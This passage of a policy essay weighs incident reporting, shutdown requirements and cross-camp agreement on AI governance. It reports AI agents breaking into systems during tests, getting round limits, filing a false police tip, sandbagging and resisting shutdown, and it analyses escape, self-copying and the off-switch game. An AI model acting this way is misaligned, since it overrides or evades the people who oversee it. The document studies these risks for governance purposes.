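Rules that require reports only after harm are the easiest for people who disagree about agency to accept, because they can recognise a death without agreeing on what caused it. The weakness of these rules is that they leave out near misses. Suppose one in 200 unauthorised actions by AI agents causes serious harm, independently of the others. It would take about 138 such actions for the chance of at least one causing serious harm to reach one half, and a regulator who received only reports of harm might learn nothing until then. Near-miss reports could let the regulator start learning after the first action.

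Reporting near misses is especially important if AI systems are agents. A system's failed attempt to escape its developer's control could be the best warning anyone gets, because a later attempt by a stronger system might succeed and be impossible to reverse. But relying too much on near misses would be risky, because a system that hid its aims until it was likely to succeed would leave few of them. A clean record would therefore provide the least reassurance about such systems, which are the ones people fear most.

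People who think of AI as a tool should want near misses reported too. Pilots in the United States have reported theirs confidentially to a system run by NASA since the 1970s, and the case for doing so doesn't depend on aeroplanes having goals. People who see AI as a tool and people who see it as an agent are more likely to disagree about which near misses matter. Someone worried about institutions might focus on a hospital's software almost giving the wrong dose, while someone worried about misalignment might focus on a model switching off its own monitor in a test where nothing was at stake.

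California's rule on deception covers one kind of near miss. In ordinary usage, deceiving someone involves trying to make them believe something false. A company that thinks models don't try to do anything could argue that its model never used a deceptive technique, no matter what the model wrote in its logs. Someone who thinks models scheme might call almost any convenient falsehood deceptive.

The rule on deception also excludes some alarming cases. Anthropic called its models' actions in the earlier break-ins "misaligned" but found no attempt to conceal them. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model still attacked, though its output acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. A model that breaks into a company's systems and records everything openly has not deceived its developer, so the rule wouldn't apply.

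SB 53 is written to avoid questions about a machine's state of mind. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". But those crimes usually depend on what the person intended or knew. Running someone over, for example, may be murder or an accident. To apply the test, an official would have to decide what the imagined human intended or knew, which brings back the question of the machine's state of mind.

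### Describing only behaviour

A more promising approach is to describe what a system did without implying why. Anthropic's alignment researchers describe agentic misalignment as a model pursuing "its own motivation" against a user's instructions, but they also list actions that can be found in a log, such as altering records, hiding a code change or mislabelling a transcript. Anthropic has also built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier has to work from recorded actions, even though "tries to escape" sounds like a claim about aims.

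Governments may be moving in this direction too. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reported that a White House task force demanded immediate disclosure of "unauthorised agent behaviour" after Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) mentions only a directive that AI firms secure their systems, so it is unclear how far any duty to disclose extends.

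Words such as "unauthorised" and "unintended" are useful because they refer to what people allowed or meant, and nobody in this dispute doubts that people have intentions. A purely behavioural rule might require a report whenever an AI system, without a person approving the particular action:

- gets past an access control or does something its instructions forbid;
- alters or deletes a record that people use to monitor it;
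- during a test, changes the system of an outside party that has not agreed to take part, or sends that party a message.

The table compares this invented rule with California's on five cases. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the vending-machine case, an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran an office shop and told staff it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer.

| Case | California's harm triggers | California's deception trigger | Behavioural rule |
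|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to police | No | No | Yes |
| Break-ins during cybersecurity tests | No, without death or injury | No | Yes |
| Link shorteners used to get round a limit | No | No | Yes |
| Vending-machine agent misleading staff | No | No | No |
| Deliberate failure in a test of dangerous capabilities | No | Possibly, if anyone could prove it | No |

The behavioural rule works well for the false tip and the break-ins, because investigators can establish what happened without deciding whether Claude wanted anything. It also rightly excludes the blazer claim, which was false but didn't bypass any control. In an earlier case, an agent deleted other people's jobs on Anthropic's cluster. That would also be reportable if the agent lacked permission, whether it was confused or had an aim.

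The link shorteners show that the rule could produce many trivial reports. Drafters would need a threshold for seriousness, which would reopen the dispute about agency. Someone who sees AI as a tool may regard a small workaround as a bug to fix, while someone who fears agents may regard it as evidence of a disposition that will matter more in a stronger model. Drafters could avoid some of this disagreement by basing the reporting deadline on what the system had access to. A workaround on a machine that holds model weights or controls a power station would need a report within days, and the rest could go into a quarterly summary. SB 53 already requires the largest developers to send the state periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

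A rule based on instructions also depends on how well people write them. The false tip broke no clear instruction, so the behavioural rule covers it only through its provision on outside parties. Drafters could not easily extend that provision beyond tests, because agents in ordinary use routinely send messages to outside parties. A developer that gave its agents vaguer instructions would also have fewer violations to report. Regulators could reduce the incentive to write vague instructions by requiring developers to prohibit certain actions, such as giving false information to public authorities.

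Deliberate failure, or sandbagging, is the hardest case, because no description of outward behaviour separates it from a real lack of ability. Rules based only on behaviour therefore leave it out. That matters little if models are not agents, but if they are, sandbagging is one of the most important things a developer could discover. A separate duty could require developers to report evidence from a model's internals or training that a test result was misleading. It would have to describe that evidence without using the word "deceptive", and people would still disagree about how much evidence was enough.

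Behavioural wording lets people with opposing views on machine agency accept most, but not all, of the same reporting rule. It works best if the report also includes the system's instructions, its permissions and a full record of its actions, so that readers can decide whether the incident involved an error, negligence or an agent pursuing a goal.

### Incidents that never reach a database

Without mandatory reports, researchers rely largely on public collections. The best known, the AI Incident Database, is built mostly from news stories. One of its entries concerns a law firm's alleged use of Claude in a court case in May 2026. The entry lists the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties, and is based on two reports. Software assigned it to the category "false or misleading information".

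Such a database is a good record of what kinds of harm reach the public, but a poor guide to how common they are. Suppose there are 100 false citations in court filings and 100 cases of agents evading controls inside companies, and journalists learn of 30 of the first and one of the second. The database would make the false citations look 30 times as common. It also couldn't have included the Philadelphia tip before October, because nobody outside Anthropic knew what it was. Relying on public reports therefore unintentionally favours the non-agentic picture, since evidence for misaligned agents is likely to appear first in internal tests.

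Incident labels can also favour one side. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor, attributes the earlier break-ins by Anthropic's models to a "malfunction" caused by misconfigured test environments. The environments were misconfigured, but Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned. Counts of malfunctions and misalignment based on such labels would partly reflect the labeller's assumptions.

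Mandatory reporting would fill some of these gaps, and would probably help on both pictures as long as it leads companies to look for incidents. A rule that counts the deadline from discovery could discourage them from looking, because a company that keeps no logs and reviews no transcripts will discover little to report. Anthropic found the tip only because it went back through old tests, and then faced public criticism for what it found. A duty to keep and check records would therefore do more good than a shorter deadline. On the agentic picture, this duty deserves high priority and should start with developers' internal agents. On the non-agentic picture, a regulator with limited staff would do better to start with the hospitals, banks and public agencies that use the products.

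## Are requirements to be able to shut AI down neutral about agency?

An authority that learns of a dangerous incident may want the company to switch the system off. Experts disagree about how easy that will be. Field's survey asked respondents to rate, out of 5, the claim that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Those who wanted society to build artificial general intelligence (AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists) "soon" gave the claim 3.4 on average, while those who thought nobody should ever build it gave the claim 1.8. Part of the difficulty is that "turning AI off" can mean anything from closing one program to halting an industry.

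### Four kinds of shutdown

The smallest kind of shutdown is stopping one running system, such as an agent that has begun deleting files it shouldn't. Somebody has to notice the problem, have permission to intervene, and find everything the agent has started. Reed and colleagues point out that an agent can recruit other AI systems to help it, so ending the original process may leave those systems running. They also describe a supply chain in which one company trains the model, another builds it into a product and a third uses it, and none controls the whole chain. For example, a bank employee might see an agent making wrong payments that only the software supplier can stop, and someone would then have to work out which payments went through.

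Withdrawing a deployed model ends access for everyone who uses it. A developer can quickly withdraw copies on its own servers, but it needs a record of every cloud provider and customer that hosts other copies, and it can't withdraw those that people have downloaded or stolen. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes an unplanned withdrawal in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the department did this because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so all users lost access. The department lifted the controls later that month.

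A company can therefore withdraw a leading model, but a narrow order may have much wider effects than officials intended. A hospital that relied on such a model would need a fallback, such as an older model, another supplier or staff who can still do the work themselves.

Halting a training run is technically simpler. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so they can stop and resume later without losing much, and no customers depend on the unfinished model. But they need a person with the authority to stop an expensive project and a rule for when to do it, such as a capability threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face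 prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Halting training doesn't stop anyone from running the saved copies, though, and a model can break into other systems before its release, as one of OpenAI's did.

Halting development across companies or countries takes far more. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that governments might use and grades the readiness of the technology for each, rating 15 high, 12 medium and 8 low. A high grade means only that no technological obstacle remains, and the measures given one include espionage, tracking key researchers and shutting down chip factories in a way that other countries can verify. Those graded low include hardware that would let chips enforce limits on their own use, and AI systems that audit other AI projects.

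Barnett and colleagues compare five plans for a halt. All of them need substantial control over computing power, and most rely on measures that are not ready. If governments act only after a dangerous model exists, limits on training can no longer prevent it, and they would have to restrict running the model or training it further. One plan would stop production of new AI chips worldwide. Rival countries could verify this fairly easily, because advanced chip factories are few, expensive and fragile. But existing chips would keep running, so the plan depends on acting before the world has enough of them to build dangerous AI.

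### What the rules cover

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to have the ability to carry out a prompt "full shutdown" in place before training began. The shutdown would have covered the training run, the finished model and modified versions, but only those the developer controlled, so it would not have applied to copies that other people had downloaded. Developers would also have had to describe the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure.

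Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to individual systems and requires that whoever oversees a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A separate article requires providers to correct, withdraw, disable or recall high-risk systems that break the rules. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely on their own. A stop button doesn't help if an agent runs overnight with nobody watching.

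Companies have also made promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 agreed to set risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that companies' safety policies now contain firm commitments to halt or to withhold deployment, and name the bodies that decide. But each company plans for itself. Anthropic, for example, has noted that it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file what they would do in specified emergencies. One of his scenarios is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. The registry might reveal that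 a cloud provider was waiting for an instruction that the developer didn't know it had to give.

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but lawmakers have proposed several. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Roll Call reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking the switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order.

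In *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three broader proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow, in effect letting officials ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to start. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline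 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the emergency power "targeted", for use on models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would let a judge in Washington block a model's release or use only if there was an imminent threat of death of, or severe injury to, more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage (The News International, 2026, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it is now. After similar criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

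| Rule or proposal | What it would stop | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | A training run and the copies a developer controls | The developer | Vetoed, 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | One high-risk system in use | The person overseeing it | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Seoul commitments | Development or release of a model that is too risky | Each company | Voluntary |
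| AI Kill Switch Act | A model that can cause catastrophic harm | Homeland Security | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | A dangerous model, or growth in capability beyond set limits | Commerce Department | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Release without approval | Commerce Department | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act | A dangerous model | Commerce Department | Bill |
| Anthropic's draft | Release or use that threatens imminent catastrophe | A judge | Under revision |

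None of these would halt development across countries. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a governance blog post from Bureau of AI, adds that a legal power to shut a model down is of little use unless people know what evidence triggers it, who may act, and whether anyone has tested the procedure. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through AISI's hardest simulated network took a little over five hours, so officials who began gathering evidence for a judge only when a similar attack started could easily be too late.

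### A voluntary delay

Anthropic's training delay of November 2026 was a milder form of restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explained that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay and its main purpose was to improve alignment and security. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

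Someone who doubts that AI has goals could support much of this, because only the extra alignment work depends much on what training instils in a model.

Neither measure switched off Anthropic's existing models or stopped its smaller-scale research. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both assessments could be right, since a delay could erase much of one company's lead while hardly slowing the field. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), which quoted the announcement, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers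 from capabilities to safety. This reassignment might matter more than the six-week delay.

Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for this optimism. Amodei's position shows that someone can take the danger of losing control of AI very seriously and still oppose a general halt.

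Critics doubt that voluntary slowdowns will last. After earlier slowdowns in 2026, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic has said that an industry-wide pause would require the leading companies to take part and to have some credible way of showing that they had slowed. In the same article, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that Anthropic really wants to slow down. The November delay is some evidence against his view, though perhaps not much if the company had to fix its security anyway.

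### The case for neutrality

Engineers fit emergency stops to lifts, stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall too fast, and carmakers recall cars with faulty brakes. None of them thinks the lift, the market or the car wants anything. Shutdown requirements for AI seem to follow the same principle that anyone who sells or operates something hazardous should be able to stop it.

The politicians behind the AI Kill Switch Act give different reasons for supporting it. Ted Lieu, its Democratic sponsor, warns that AI systems can "go rogue" and resist human intervention. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican co-sponsor, speaks of stewardship and keeping control of "the technology we build". Altman and his colleague Leo Gao also give different reasons why AI development might need to slow. Axios quotes Altman saying that companies may have to pace development to give society time to "harden" against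 new capabilities, a reason anyone worried about misuse could accept. Gao wants a coordinated slowdown because he expects an "intelligence explosion" that people might not survive.

Shutdown also has the practical advantage that nobody needs to diagnose the problem first. If an agent is sending thousands of fraudulent emails, its operator can stop it and ask later whether the cause was a hacker, a bad prompt or an aim the model picked up in training.

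This supports the ability to stop a system or withdraw a model, as long as that power has limits. A government could use a shutdown order to punish a company it disliked, and an attacker who gained control of the shutdown mechanism could cut off every hospital that used the model. Both dangers come from people, so they should worry someone who regards AI as a tool at least as much as someone who doesn't.

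The analogy with lifts is imperfect because a lift doesn't respond to the prospect of somebody pressing its emergency stop. The stop may fail because a cable is worn, but engineers can measure how often it fails and add a second one. If each fails independently once in a thousand uses, both will fail together once in a million. That estimate is unreliable for a system that has a reason to disable the stops and can reach them, because whatever lets it disable one may let it disable the other.

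### The off-switch game

Whether an agent would have such a reason depends on its incentives. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple model of a robot and a human. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce what it intends to do and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is good for the human, but it isn't certain what that is.

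Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Being off is worth 0. The expected values are:

- act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switch itself off: 0
- wait for an informed human to decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the human will allow the action if it is good and prevent it if it is bad. The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is the value of waiting minus the value of the best alternative, or 6 − 0 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

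The benefit of waiting comes from what the human knows. If the human decided by coin toss, waiting would be worth 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 0 = −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

The incentive to wait also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. In the table, the payoffs stay at +10 and −20 and only the probability changes. The last column gives the human error rate at which waiting stops being the best option, assuming the human makes the wrong choice at a fixed rate.

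| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for an informed human | Advantage of waiting over the best alternative | Human error rate at which the advantage disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by waiting for a human to decide whether to switch it off, and if it expects the human to make any mistakes, it does better to bypass the switch. This can be sensible, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the child an off switch. But a robot that was wrongly certain would reason in the same way, leaving the human unable to correct it.

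The table's model of human error differs from that of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who assume that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. They also assume that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions and finds that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics.

All of this assumes that the robot wants what is good for the human. Suppose instead that it has a goal of its own and values the action at +10 whatever the human thinks. Acting at once is worth 10 to it, while waiting is worth only 6, because the human will stop it 40% of the time. Doubts about what the human wants won't make it more willing to wait, because it isn't trying to give the human what they want. So the game describes how one might design an agent that accepts shutdown, but it doesn't show that a company's agents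 will be like that.

An image classifier, unlike the robot, can't disable its off switch. To that extent, shutdown is an engineering problem for tools and an incentive problem for agents. But a system can have an incentive to avoid shutdown without having goals of its own. If a developer rewards a model during training for finishing tasks, and an interruption counts as a failure, training may reinforce behavior that avoids interruptions. So even someone who regards AI agents as products that carry out their users' instructions has reason to worry about whether they can be shut down.

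### What does resistance mean?

AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down in some tests and complied in others. People interpret the resistance in at least three ways. Some see it as evidence of a goal, since a model pursuing an outcome would have the incentive just described. Others think the model is imitating characters from the many stories in its training text about machines that refuse to die. A third explanation is that the model received conflicting instructions. If it is told to finish a task and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, it has to disobey one instruction, and it may simply have misjudged which was more important.

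If conflicting instructions caused the problem, clearer instructions should solve it. But better compliance wouldn't rule out that the model has a goal, because a model with a goal might also start to comply once it recognised the test.

The operator of a power station doesn't need to know which of the three explanations is right before deciding where to put the model's off switch. Under all three, the switch should be out of the model's reach, because once the model disables it, the operator can't use it, even if the cause was only a badly written prompt.

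### One switch, different specifications

The ability to stop a single system or withdraw a model probably does more good than harm whether or not AI systems have goals. A halt across companies and countries is much less neutral. Barnett and colleagues give four reasons for such a halt: loss of control, misuse, war and the concentration of power. Only the first requires AI systems to pursue goals. But they acknowledge that their measures would be a "significant expansion of international governmental authority", and someone who thinks the main danger comes from institutions could consider that worse than the problem it solves. By Narayanan and Kapoor's tests for extraordinary measures, a worldwide halt would act before there was evidence of harm and burden many people who were not responsible for any. Ordering a company to withdraw one model after an incident would avoid both problems, or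 at least greatly reduce them.

The two pictures also imply different conditions for issuing the same order. Suppose that withdrawing a widely used model would cost its customers $100 million but would certainly prevent the harm in question. Withdrawal is worthwhile if the chance of a $1 billion cyberattack exceeds 10%, or if the chance of a permanent loss of control, which an official counts as a $1 trillion loss, exceeds 0.01%. A law that requires an imminent threat to life or property suits the cyberattack case better, because a system that has escaped its developer and is quietly copying itself may not threaten anyone imminently.

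Whether a model is an agent also affects how complete a shutdown must be. Suppose a developer is running 300 copies of a model, and each has an independent 99% chance of obeying a stop command. On average 297 will stop, which removes nearly all the harm if the model is just a faulty product. But the chance that all 300 stop is only about 5%, and a system that can copy itself might need only one copy left running to spread again. Someone worried about that would put more money into tracking copies and securing weights, and less into making the stop command faster.

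People who disagree about whether AI systems are agents would also prioritize shutdown differently. If AI is a tool, the ability to shut it down is a cheap and dependable safeguard, though it doesn't stop criminals who have downloaded their own copy of a model. If AI systems are agents, shutdown is more important but less dependable, since the systems people most need to stop may be the best at avoiding it. A funder who expects such systems would want to spend heavily on research into why a model would accept shutdown. That research would hold little interest for someone who thinks shutdown only requires a working off switch.

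The hardest design conflict is over how gently to stop a system. The EU's rule calls for a halt in a safe state, which makes sense for software that controls a chemical plant or is halfway through a set of payments. But a system with a reason to avoid shutdown could use the delay to copy itself or alter records. An operator could compromise by telling the system to finish safely and using separate equipment that the system can't reach to cut the power after a fixed interval. People would still disagree about the length of the interval, since a chemical engineer might want ten minutes and someone who fears a rogue agent might want none.

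## Where do the opposed camps agree, and is agreement without shared reasons enough?

People who disagree about how long a failing system should get to shut down can still agree that it needs an emergency stop. In 2025, some of the best-known writers on both sides listed what they agreed on. Events over the next year tested several of the forecasts in their list.

### The joint statement

In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. Narayanan and Kapoor, in "AI as Normal Technology", published the same month, expected gradual change. That July, Kapoor attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, with Thomas Larsen, who had worked on *AI 2027*, and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They looked for strongly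 held disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, couldn't find any.

Carlini wrote a first draft of what the two sides had in common. Narayanan, Kapoor, Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland then revised it until it represented their views. Asterisk published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November 2025. Five of its eleven points are mostly forecasts, and six are mostly about policy.

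Several of the forecasts refer to "strong AGI", meaning AI systems that learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans. Both sides expect AI to be a normal technology until then and to "mostly function as a tool". They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. The policies are roughly these:

- Governments and companies should invest in alignment research, including interpretability, but nobody should rely on alignment as the last line of defence. People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
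- Current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.
- Developers of frontier AI should have to disclose their safety measures. Independent auditors should evaluate systems during and after training, and whistleblowers and outside researchers need better protection.
- Governments should build the expertise to follow AI's progress and help evaluate models.
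- AI should spread through the economy, because it brings immediate benefits and helps defenders learn to use it.
- Governments should watch for a secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI inside a company without the public knowing.

The statement takes no position on whether AI systems have goals. Because misalignment doesn't require goals, Narayanan and Kapoor can agree that AI systems are misaligned and will remain so on the current trajectory.

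The statement clearly endorses three of the six interventions that both sides tend to support: evaluations, interpretability and incident reporting. It doesn't mention weight security or the ability to shut systems down, although its call for "mechanisms for controlling AI systems" could include both. It also doesn't mention limits to computing power or whether companies may publish model weights. This omission is easier to explain, because Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting access to powerful AI makes society more fragile.

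The two camps also disagree about how long safeguards other than alignment will work. These include monitoring a system, limiting its permissions and requiring a person to approve its actions. In a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that controlling AI without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept that such safeguards help with weaker systems, but expect them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

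Suppose a bank lets an AI agent propose payments and has an employee approve each one. This works as long as the employee can tell a bad payment from a good one. If the agent becomes far better at making bad payments look legitimate than the employee is at spotting them, the approval step gives little protection. Both camps would recommend that step today, but only one expects it to stop working.

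### Four groups of resilience policies

Narayanan and Kapoor had drawn up a similar list seven months earlier, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They wanted to increase resilience, which is society's capacity to absorb, limit and recover from harm. They sorted the policies that might increase it into four groups and called the first three "no regret".

| Group | Examples | What the joint statement endorses |
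|---|---|---|
| Protecting the foundations of democracy | A free press, equitable labour markets | None of it |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research funding, transparency from developers, expertise in government, international cooperation, AI literacy | The first three |
| Defences that help whatever happens with AI | Early warning systems, reporting of adverse events, protection for whistleblowers and researchers, incentives for defenders to use AI | Most of it, at least in outline |
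| Defences that might make a superintelligence harder to control | Competition, including open model releases; wide availability of AI for defence; several competing regulators | Neither open releases nor competing regulators |

Narayanan and Kapoor hoped that people with very different beliefs about AI could agree on the first three groups. The joint statement largely confirms this for the second and third. It omits the first, perhaps because that group has little to do with AI specifically, since a free press would be worth protecting even without language models.

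The third and fourth groups are hard to tell apart. The third includes incentives for defenders to use AI, while the fourth includes ensuring wide access to AI for defence. The difference seems to be that a government can pay hospitals to use AI tools and still restrict the underlying model later, but it can't easily restrict a model once it has ensured that everyone has a copy.

Even the incentives may not be entirely free of regret. A hospital that uses an AI agent to repair its software has to give the agent access to that software. If the agent has hidden aims, the hospital has paid for a system that could compromise its software. The joint statement's partial answer is to treat the agent as possibly misaligned and refuse it autonomous control. The agent could propose repairs for a person to install, though this would be somewhat slower.

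### Earlier agreements

Kokotajlo had already found common ground with an opponent in 2024. He and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, disagreed about SB 1047, the California AI bill. Shortly after the governor vetoed it, they published TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They proposed that companies should:

- announce when a model first reaches a major new capability, without revealing how they achieved it;
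- publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow;
- publish their arguments that their models are safe, leaving out sensitive details;
- protect whistleblowers, with the wording in the final version of SB 1047 as a starting point.

Ball and Kokotajlo describe transparency as "lower-downside" than other regulation, which helps explain why it appears on nearly every shared list. It also produces evidence that could help settle the underlying dispute. But their proposal would not require a regulator to approve the companies' safety arguments. Someone who expects a catastrophe might well want that requirement, and leaving it out probably made agreement easier.

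For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts to rate their agreement with 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 51 replied. All but one of the statements had majority agreement. The table gives average ratings for some statements that resemble the policies discussed so far.

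| What companies should do | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Report safety incidents | 1.7 |
| Have an emergency plan, for example for switching systems off | 1.6 |
| Protect themselves against espionage | 1.6 |
| Not open-source unsafe models | 1.3 |
| Register large training runs with a government beforehand | 1.1 |

The joint statement leaves out compute governance and open-sourcing, and support is weakest for the measures closest to those subjects, registering training runs and limiting open-sourcing. Even so, the average response to every measure is positive, and only 13.7% of respondents disagreed with the statement on open-sourcing.

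Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording of their statements increased agreement. Respondents gave about 45 ratings each and typically finished in 11 minutes, which leaves at most about 15 seconds per statement. That is enough time to agree that companies should test for dangerous capabilities, but hardly enough to consider who should do the testing or what should follow from a bad result. The survey also didn't ask for reasons, so we can't tell from it whether the experts who agreed had the same picture of AI. Most of them had worked on the safety or governance of advanced AI, and about half worked at leading AI companies, so probably few respondents doubted the whole picture of AI as an agent.

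Agreement on research is even broader. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), lists contributors from rival companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei.

The 2026 edition adds a fourth area of research, societal resilience, to risk assessment, development and control, because growing misuse and malfunctions have shown that prevention isn't enough. That brings it closer to Narayanan and Kapoor. But it also calls for research on AI systems that undermine human control, which the other side fears most. Rivals can sign such a document partly because they lose little by sharing safety research. For example, they can agree to study safeguards that still work after others retrain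 an open model, without deciding whether anyone should release such a model.

### Agreeing on the measure but not the reason

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an agreement *incompletely theorized* when people agree on a concrete measure without sharing the reasons for it. Three colleagues might agree that their canteen should serve less meat because one cares about animals, another about the climate and the third about the cost. They can change the menu without deciding which reason matters most. The idea comes from constitutional law, and *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) gives the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example.

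The philosopher John Rawls had a related idea, the *overlapping consensus*, in which people with incompatible religious or moral doctrines support the same principles of justice, each for reasons within their own doctrine. Rawls was concerned with the basic principles of a political system, whereas Sunstein's colleagues in the canteen needn't share any principle. Rawls also distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce that each side would break once it was strong enough to win. A Catholic and an atheist who both sincerely value religious freedom will go on supporting it even after one side gains a majority.

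The two sides' agreement about AI depends more on the facts than on which side has more power. Kokotajlo is unlikely to give up on transparency just because his side gains influence. But either side could decide that the shared policies were inadequate or pointless if AI progressed much faster or slower than that side expected.

Stix and Maas applied Sunstein's idea to a different split in AI policy, between people worried about present harms such as biased algorithms and people worried about much more advanced systems. They suggested that the two groups could cooperate on issues such as military AI and disinformation. They assume that experts have more influence when they act together, and support this with historical cases. In 2003, a public quarrel between the chemist Richard Smalley and Eric Drexler, who later proposed Comprehensive AI Services, helped divide nanotechnology into two hostile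 camps. By contrast, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete policy goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those systems.

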